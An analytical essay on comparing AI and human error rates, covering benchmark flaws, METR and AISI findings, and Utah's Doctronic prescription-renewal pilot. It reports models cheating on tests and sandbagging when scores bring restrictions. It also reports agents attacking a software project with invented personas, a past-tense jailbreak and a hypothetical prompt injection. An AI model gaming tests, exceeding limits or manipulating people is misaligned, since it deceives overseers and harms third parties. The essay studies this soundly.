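Waymo divides its crashes by the miles its cars have driven. A developer could divide a language model's errors by the number of requests it has handled, but one request may be a spelling question and another may be to do a month's accounts. The total therefore mixes different tasks, and the mix may be quite different next month. This is a bigger problem for premise 5 than the distribution shift a car meets in a new city, where most of the driving is still familiar.

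Developers mostly rely on benchmarks instead, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for marking the answers. Benchmark creators often choose tasks because software can mark them automatically. A model that scores 90 percent on a benchmark can be expected to do as well on future requests only if they resemble the benchmark's tasks.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between test results and performance in real use the "evaluation gap" and gives several reasons for it. Models can find shortcuts to the right answers on multiple-choice tests, and some have trained on the questions that testers later ask them. Testers also can't anticipate every way people will phrase a request. In one study, rewording harmful requests in the past tense got around a model's safety training.

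Leading models pass medical licensing exams. Yet in a study of more than 300,000 real interactions, cited by Bengio and colleagues, models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. This doesn't show that the models were worse than doctors, who also give unsafe answers, but it does show that a model can score well and still make dangerous mistakes. In another study, researchers adjusted models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, but they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

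OpenAI has tried to build a benchmark closer to real use. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, the company started with surveys of how people spend their time, then asked about 4,000 people what they wanted help with. About 100 users wrote the tasks and the marking criteria. GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, scored 98 percent on managing volunteers before a flood and 90.4 percent on planning meals for a parent with diabetes. Its overall score was 80 percent, so it presumably did much worse on some other tasks. The benchmark is a better guide to everyday use than a maths exam, but the task writers had to show that they knew what a right answer looked like, and people who need help often don't know that.

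### Two systems that swap places

A general-purpose AI can do well on one task and badly on another, so its average error rate is a less reliable guide to how it will do on a particular task. Bengio and colleagues describe general-purpose AI as "jagged", meaning that it can excel at hard tasks and fail at easy ones. In one study they cite, models correctly answered 79 percent of questions about everyday culture in the United States but 12 percent of those about Ethiopia. In another, models did worse on maths problems when researchers added irrelevant information.

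Those results are from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved since, but their abilities are still uneven. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Models were still improving exponentially at some tasks and were stronger at coding than at tasks that need judgement. When METR had models design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

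Uneven ability can change which system is best. The table gives invented error rates for two AI systems and an office worker.

| | System A | System B | Office worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 2% | 5% | 4% |
| Tax questions | 20% | 8% | 10% |
| Test with 90 letters and 10 tax questions | 3.8% | 5.3% | 4.6% |
| Tax season, with 50 of each | 11% | 6.5% | 7% |

In the test, System A makes fewer errors than the worker and System B makes more. This order reverses in tax season, although neither the systems nor the worker has changed. System A makes fewer errors than System B only while tax questions make up less than 20 percent of the work.

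This can happen with narrow AI too, as with the hypothetical eye-scan program, but there the hospital knew which patients to send to a doctor instead. The office could likewise give its letters to A and its tax questions to B, but the table has no row for other requests, such as translating a lease.

The mix of tasks also depends on how well the AI performs. People who find that it writes short programs well will probably ask for longer ones, so its error rate in use could rise even as it improves. And premise 3 requires a separate human benchmark for each task. The right comparison may be an accountant for the tax questions and a doctor for the rash, but for many requests the realistic alternative is a web search or no help at all.

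A model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports OpenAI's finding that a newer model answered 62.5 percent of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, that would mean about 91 percent accuracy on each attempt. A test that asked each question once would then show about 91 percent accuracy, but not that the model got more than a third of the questions wrong at least once in five attempts.

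### When cheating counts as success

Premise 2 requires one definition of error, but testers can disagree about what counts as an error even in the same piece of work. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

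GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in this way. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates, which depend on how it treats such attempts.

| Cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
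|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest. By comparison, Waymo's correction for unreported injuries raises the human crash rate by only 47 percent. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for a company that wants working software, because copying a program from the answer key doesn't show that the model can do the next job. But someone worried about what the model could do to a bank's computers has good reason to treat the cheating as a sign of ability. Excluding the cheating attempts isn't neutral either, because it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

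METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks by November 2026, but the problem remains. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure".

### Broken questions

Sometimes the test itself is flawed. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised against using that popular coding benchmark because it was increasingly contaminated, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Each SWE-bench Pro task requires a model to change real software, and hidden tests check the result. Leading models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

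In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Human engineers worked in parallel, five to a task, and put the number at 249, or 34.1 percent. Neither group examined the other 445 tasks as closely, so more of the benchmark may be broken.

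Some of the hidden tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, and so rejected correct programs. Others checked so little that an unfinished program could pass. Because these faults push the score both up and down, no single factor can correct it.

The pass rate was also suspiciously high. If the engineers were right, 482 tasks were sound, but a model that scored 80.3 percent passed about 587, including at least 105 broken ones. Tests that checked too little were the main fault in only about 69 tasks, so the model must have passed at least 36 whose main fault was something else, such as a requirement it had no fair way of knowing about. It may have guessed well, or the engineers may have been too strict. It may also have seen the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models,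 had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Tests of medical AI also contain wrong answers, but later diagnoses can correct many of them because whether a woman has cancer remains the question from one trial to the next. Developers of general-purpose AI often have to replace the whole test, so they can't compare the new scores with the old ones.

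### Models that recognise a test

Even a benchmark with perfect questions and fair marking would measure only how a model behaves in a test. A model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. This doesn't require any intent to deceive, since the model may have learned to respond differently to text that looks like an exam.

Bengio and colleagues report that leading models now regularly identify test questions as tests. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, wrote in its reasoning that a strange task might be a test of whether it would claim to have finished work it hadn't done. In other experiments, models scored lower on ability tests when researchers told them a high score would lead to restrictions. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment.

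An invented example shows how this could mislead testers. A model never breaks its instructions when it recognises a test, but otherwise does so in 5 percent of tasks. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, testers see it break its instructions in 1 percent of them. The next version recognises 96 percent, so they see a rate of 0.2 percent. They may conclude that the model has become five times as reliable, although its behaviour in real use has not changed.

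The error can also go the other way. A model that mistakes a real situation for a fictional exercise might do things it would otherwise avoid. More tests of the same kind won't fix either error, because a larger sample only reduces uncertainty due to chance.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more worrying tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. A falling error rate would therefore not clearly justify trusting an AI over a human.

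Waymo's crash record avoids this problem because it comes from use. It covers every driverless mile on city streets, and the crashes happened while the cars were carrying passengers or driving to collect them. Even if the software could tell that researchers were keeping count, it would have to drive safely on all those miles to produce the same record, so the passengers would be safe too. Tests of narrow AI before release are more vulnerable, because a developer can choose easy roads or adjust a car until it passes a known set of manoeuvres. But then the developer, not the AI, has made the test unrepresentative, and an inspector can choose different roads.

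### Nineteen actions in ten runs

Errors also differ in how much harm they can do (premise 6). The worst a mammography program can do to a patient is mislead her doctors. A self-driving car can kill the people in and around it, but it acts only by steering, braking and accelerating. An AI agent with an internet connection can write to strangers, open accounts and run programs, and its developers can't list beforehand every harmful thing it might do.

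In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, disclosed a case of this. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

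In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Some prompts were misconfigured, so the agent wrongly believed it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. But agents sometimes went beyond their limits even when they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents believed they were in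 a fictional scenario.

Ten runs in 122 is 8 percent, but that figure depends on how often AISI ran each model. The count was 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5, 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0 of 44 for the other five models combined. One agent also left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent and an ordinary confidence interval would be too narrow.

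Nobody can say whether 8 percent is better or worse than the human rate, because no one has recorded how often human security testers given the same challenge invent identities and attack a stranger's project. It also isn't clear what would count as a run for a human, since it could be an afternoon's attempt or a whole contract. Researchers could hire professionals to try the challenge 122 times, but they would know they could lose their jobs or go to prison. Their rate would probably be close to zero, and it would partly measure the law's effect on them.

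AISI's report was one of several that summer. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) places it in a growing string of disclosures about models that took unsanctioned actions against people, organisations and online services during cybersecurity tests. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also treats it as part of a growing problem of control. These incidents show that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it happens in an ordinary office, where the filters are on and nobody has asked the agent to hack anything.

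A low error rate can be a poor guide if even a few errors are enormous. Suppose, with invented figures, that a human assistant makes a $100 mistake in 2 percent of tasks. An agent makes one in only 1 percent, but once in a million tasks it also causes $10 million of damage. The assistant's mistakes cost an average of $2 per task and the agent's cost $11, although the agent makes about half as many. A test of 100,000 tasks would have a 90 percent chance of missing the $10 million error. Human assistants can do great damage too, so a fair comparison would need a figure for them as well, but nobody knows whether the agent's figure should be $10 million or $10 billion.

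### People are general too

A defender of general-purpose AI could reply that the same objections apply to people, and we trust them anyway. Someone who passes a 40-minute driving test is allowed to drive anywhere in the country for decades. Doctors take exams on a small part of medicine and then treat patients unlike any in the exam. People also know when they are being tested, and a learner who never speeds with an examiner beside her might speed the next day.

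This is a good answer to anyone who wants a separate test for every task, since no doctor could meet that standard. An AI's abilities are also related to each other. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models' scores on a general index of capability roughly predict their time horizons on coding tasks. A good general score is therefore some evidence about how a model will do on a task that nobody has tested.

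But we trust a doctor after an exam partly because, as with driving tests, we have long experience of what passing it implies about a person. Someone who can diagnose a rare disease can almost certainly count the tablets in a picture. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models do badly at basic counting in images, so we can't make the same inference about a model. The exam is also only part of the evidence, since doctors spend years working under supervision before they practise alone. And trust in people is narrower than the reply assumes, since a hospital that trusts a dermatologist with rashes doesn't let her operate on brains.

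A faulty model can also harm many more people than a bad doctor can, because she only has time to see so many patients, while the model may answer millions of people in a day, with the same faults in every copy.

### Do millions of users make up for it?

Wide use might eventually provide evidence that benchmarks can't. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, which is more exposure than any driverless fleet has. Some companies have begun publishing records of how their own staff use AI. Naam, a technology writer, analysed such figures from OpenAI and Google and found that models succeeded 80 percent of the time on research tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates of those task lengths were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

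Part of this gap may arise because METR times programmers with general skills, while Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. A full tenfold difference would leave gaps of about threefold and fourfold. His benchmark estimates are also extrapolations from an index of capability, and he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards because some requests were ambiguous or impossible. The exact multiples are therefore doubtful. Still, the records come from real work, so they give a manager at OpenAI better evidence about the company's own research than any benchmark could.

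A manager elsewhere can't rely much on those figures, because her staff ask for different things. The figures also go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before anyone could have followed the first model's users for long. Waymo also changes its software often, but its cars still do the same job after each change, and what counts as a crash stays the same.

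Most users don't check a general-purpose AI's answers, or can't. Someone who asks about a rash and gets bad advice may recover anyway and never find out. Even experts misjudge how much an AI helps them. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, AI slowed experienced programmers by 19 percent on complex tasks, although they believed it had made them faster. Hundreds of millions of satisfied users are therefore weak evidence of a low error rate. The researchers in the Swedish mammography trial could find many hidden errors because they knew which disease to look for and kept following the women. An organisation could look for hidden errors in a similar way if it picked one kind of request, kept the same version of the model and checked what happened afterwards.

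## Can a general-purpose AI be trusted with one fixed task?

General-purpose AI is hard to judge mostly because evaluators don't know what people will ask it to do. A regulator can remove much of that uncertainty by allowing one version of a model to do one task, with a short list of permitted actions and a known group of users. Someone can then count its errors and compare them with those of the people who do the task now. Utah has been trying something close to this with prescription renewals since January 2026.

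### What Utah allowed

Doctronic, a New York company, runs a chatbot that discusses health questions with the public. In the Utah pilot, the AI can only renew a prescription that a licensed clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, but no controlled substances. State and federal laws don't technically allow an AI to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled it wouldn't intervene.

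A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that records what pharmacies have dispensed, and asks her about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It then either recommends the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

The original agreement reduced doctors' review in three steps. A doctor would check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy, then every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it reached the pharmacy, and finally a monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent. The state has since tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 reviewed prescriptions of its own, and the office's approval, before the AI can send renewals in that group directly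 to pharmacists. Under the old rule, advance review for blood thinners could have ended after 250 patients, even if most of them took allergy tablets.

Even so, 250 renewals is a small sample. By the rule of three, finding no dangerous ones among them would still be consistent with a rate of 12 per 1,000.

### What the restrictions restore

Fixing the task restores premise 1 and makes it easier to agree on what counts as an error (premise 2). But a narrow task can still require broad judgement. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that patients who come in for a prescription renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and the clinician has to work out whether the drug is causing it. Almost any new illness could affect whether an old prescription is still suitable.

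Limiting the AI's actions helps with premise 6 by ruling out some of the worst harms. An ordinary program can enforce the limit by rejecting any order for an unlisted drug or a different dose, whatever the language model writes. A model that can only approve a renewal or call a doctor can't open accounts or pressure strangers, which agents did in AISI's tests, but it can still approve a blood thinner for someone who is bleeding.

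Keeping the same version of the model supports premise 5, because past results then come from the system that patients will use. The "version" has to include the model, its instructions and its drug database. Utah didn't fix the version. In its proposal, which is part of the agreement, Doctronic promises regular updates and says it will use clinical outcomes to train the AI. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports a warning from Michelle Mello of Stanford that vendors may change a tool significantly after adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. Never updating a system would also be dangerous, since it would miss new drug warnings, so the sensible rule is to retest it after any important change.

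Restricting the users makes the mix of cases more predictable, which helps with premises 3 and 5. Patients in the pilot are Utah residents who already have a prescription. But they choose whether to use the AI, and those who do may be healthier, busier or less attached to a doctor than other patients.

None of these restrictions controls what a patient types. A mammography program takes an image and returns a score, but a language model receives both its instructions and the patient's messages as text. A patient might write that her doctor has told the system to skip the safety questions, and the model might skip them. She might also describe chest pain halfway through a request to renew her allergy tablets, which would make it an emergency.

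An outside team that attacked Doctronic's system found potential vulnerabilities, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office judged that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users. That is some reassurance about honest patients but little about people who try to fool the system, though excluding controlled substances removes much of their motive.

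### The agreement figures

Before the pilot, Doctronic told the state that its AI's treatment plans had matched those of doctors in 99.2 percent of cases. The figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, not renewals, that the company's founders co-wrote. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in only 81 percent of those cases. One founder, Adam Oskowitz, called the system "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The study did not measure harm, and 500 cases would be too few to support his claim even if it had.

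Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports more relevant but less impressive figures from the pilot's first five months. The table converts the published percentages into results per 1,000 requests.

| AI's decision | Requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) |
| Pass to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87 (thought the AI overly cautious) |

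Doctors therefore agreed with the AI in about 85 percent of all cases. If the 87 "overly cautious" cases were safe to renew, a program that approved every request would have matched the doctors' judgment in 74 percent. The AI did better, but the comparison makes the headline figure of 91 percent agreement on renewals less striking.

A second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, and at least one of the two approved 97 percent of the AI's recommendations. The second review could only raise the approval rate from the first doctor's 91 percent, because it left out the 655 cases that the first doctor had approved. If second doctors had also reviewed those cases and questioned 9 percent of them, both doctors would have approved only about 83 percent of the recommendations.

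The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* also reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks. This suggests that the AI decides much as the reviewers do. The reviewers were doctors who worked for Doctronic, but the state has started an independent evaluation.

High agreement with doctors doesn't guarantee a low rate of harm. Suppose 20 of 1,000 prescription renewals are dangerous because of blood test results that the AI never sees. If the AI approves all 1,000, and so does a doctor who reads only what the AI has gathered, they agree every time but put 20 patients in danger. Agreement can also fall when care improves, for instance if the AI notices a drug interaction that a hurried doctor overlooks.

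After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. But a doctor had authorised every renewal, and the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, so there was no record yet of the AI working alone.

### Which renewals is the AI competing with?

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately, saying it had learned about the agreement only once the system was live. The board argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, and that patients who keep refilling without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians also objects to an AI approving renewals unless a physician reviews them at the time. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill, but this answers the objection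 only for the first phase.

Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes how renewals often work in practice, whereas the board described how they should work. A doctor covering for a colleague may go through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah's pharmacists can give an emergency supply of many drugs without asking the prescriber. The AI should be compared with this actual practice, because that is what it would replace. Unfortunately, the memo also says that there are few precise national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals, so nobody has a good human error rate to compare with the AI's.

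The memo acknowledges that the AI lacks some relevant information. Surescripts shows that a pharmacy dispensed a drug, but it doesn't reliably show that the patient's kidneys have since begun to fail or that a hospital told her to stop taking it. The office chose to encourage patients to share their health records instead of requiring it, partly on the grounds that the drug list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory tests. But the list protects patients less than the office suggests. It includes metformin, a diabetes drug that the memo gives as an example of why kidney tests matter. It also includes chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug for which the memo proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

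The board's pressure improved the pilot. The state removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and the memo proposed that the AI ask about bleeding before each refill of three drugs that prevent clots. The office also objected to the clause in Doctronic's terms of service that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Companies in the programme can no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and must carry insurance that covers AI or insure themselves.

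Some patients would otherwise get no renewal. According to one estimate in the memo, 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. A patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets can have a stroke. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30 percent of the harm from missed medication to "friction" in getting prescriptions, but his examples include being unable to afford the drug, which a faster renewal wouldn't fix. The state had no robust evidence of benefits in its early update.

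A good record on renewals also wouldn't justify letting an AI take on other medical tasks. Utah has authorised another company's AI to diagnose and treat mild acne, and in October it approved three more health pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). Choosing a treatment is a different task from continuing one, so each of these systems needs its own evidence.

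### When anyone can ask anything

In a renewal, the system asks the questions, but a person who opens a chatbot because she feels ill has to decide what to mention. The model can perform much worse as a result. Andrew Bean and colleagues tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used one of three language models from 2024, while a control group used whatever they normally would.

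Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than the control group. The users often left out important details and didn't always pick the right suggestion from the model's answer. Newer models may ask better questions, but only a test that includes users can show whether they do.

Judging urgency is also hard for a model that receives a complete description. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested OpenAI's health chatbot on 60 scenarios, each in 16 variations. The chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 percent of the emergencies. We can't tell from invented scenarios how often this happens to real users, but Utah's system must avoid the same error when a patient mentions chest pain.

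*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Robert Korom and colleagues, covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics that Penda Health runs in Kenya. Some clinicians had a tool based on GPT-4o that warned them about possible mistakes as they worked, but they stayed in charge. Independent physicians judged that these clinicians made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without the tool. Patients' reports of their recovery showed no clear difference between the two groups. OpenAI and Penda staff took part in the research. The results support giving clinicians such a tool in similar clinics, but they don't show how well the model would do without a clinician who could ignore a bad warning.

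### Checking the answer instead

For some tasks, people don't need to trust the AI because they can check its output. In mathematics, an author can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules. If the proof passes, it makes no difference whether a famous mathematician wrote it or an AI that had failed 999 times. People still have to trust the checking program and make sure the formal statement of the theorem means what they intended.

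A recommendation to keep taking a drug has no such check. Whether it is right depends on what happens over the next few months and on facts about the patient's body, some of which nobody has measured. A good outcome doesn't prove the decision was sound, since most people who take an unsuitable drug for another month come to no harm.

Software can check parts of a prescription renewal, such as whether the dose matches the last prescription and whether a required blood test is on file. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 renewals, and a simple program can block 30 of them with these checks. The state then only needs evidence about the other 20, which involve judgement.

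### A test for one kind of tablet

A state could test an AI on a single task, such as renewing prescriptions for common blood-pressure tablets at an unchanged dose. It would use the same version of the AI throughout and take a random sample of 4,000 requests from real patients, including confused and badly spelled ones. The AI and the clinicians who normally handle renewals would each decide every case without seeing the other's answer. When they disagreed, a doctor with the full health record would decide what the patient got. Staff would separately test how the AI handles deliberate attempts to fool it, because a random sample might contain none.

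Two doctors from outside the company would then grade every decision, including those on which the AI and the clinicians agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. They would see the full record and what happened to the patient over the next three months. They would get every decision in the same format, so that they wouldn't know whether the AI or a clinician had made it.

Before the trial, doctors and patients would agree on how much worse one error is than another. The results below are invented.

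| Error | Weight | Clinicians | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless delay or referral | 1 | 200 | 480 |
| Renewal that should have waited for a test | 10 | 120 | 60 |
| Renewal likely to cause serious harm | 200 | 4 | 3 |
| All errors, unweighted | | 324 | 543 |
| All errors, weighted by harm | | 2,200 | 1,680 |

The AI makes 68 percent more errors than the clinicians, but its weighted total is 24 percent lower because most of its errors are needless referrals. Its advantage on serious errors could easily be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for its number of serious errors, like the one for Waymo's three serious crashes, runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. At the upper end, the AI's weighted total would be 2,840, which is worse than the clinicians'.

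The state should therefore set a separate limit for serious errors, such as requiring the upper end of the interval to be below 2 per 1,000. With 3 serious errors in 4,000 requests, the upper end is 2.2, so a doctor would keep checking every renewal while the trial continued to 8,000 requests. If the AI made only two more serious errors, the upper end would fall to about 1.5. The AI could then renew these tablets alone, provided that its weighted total was still lower than the clinicians'. The state would have to plan this second analysis before the trial began, because a company that can extend a trial whenever it likes will eventually get a lucky result.

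The state would also announce what would end the permission. It would suspend the permission at once if any change of dose or unlisted drug got through. A new version of the AI would have to pass a new test, as would any version that made four or more serious errors in a block of 1,000 graded renewals. An AI as safe as the clinicians would make that many errors in only about 2 percent of blocks, while one five times as dangerous would do so in 73 percent.

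This last rule works quickly only if graders see enough cases. If they checked a tenth of renewals, as Utah's final phase might, the AI would have handled 10,000 patients by the time they had graded 1,000 cases, and an AI five times as dangerous would have put about 50 of those patients at risk of serious harm. Grading half the renewals in the first months would cut the number at risk to about 10.
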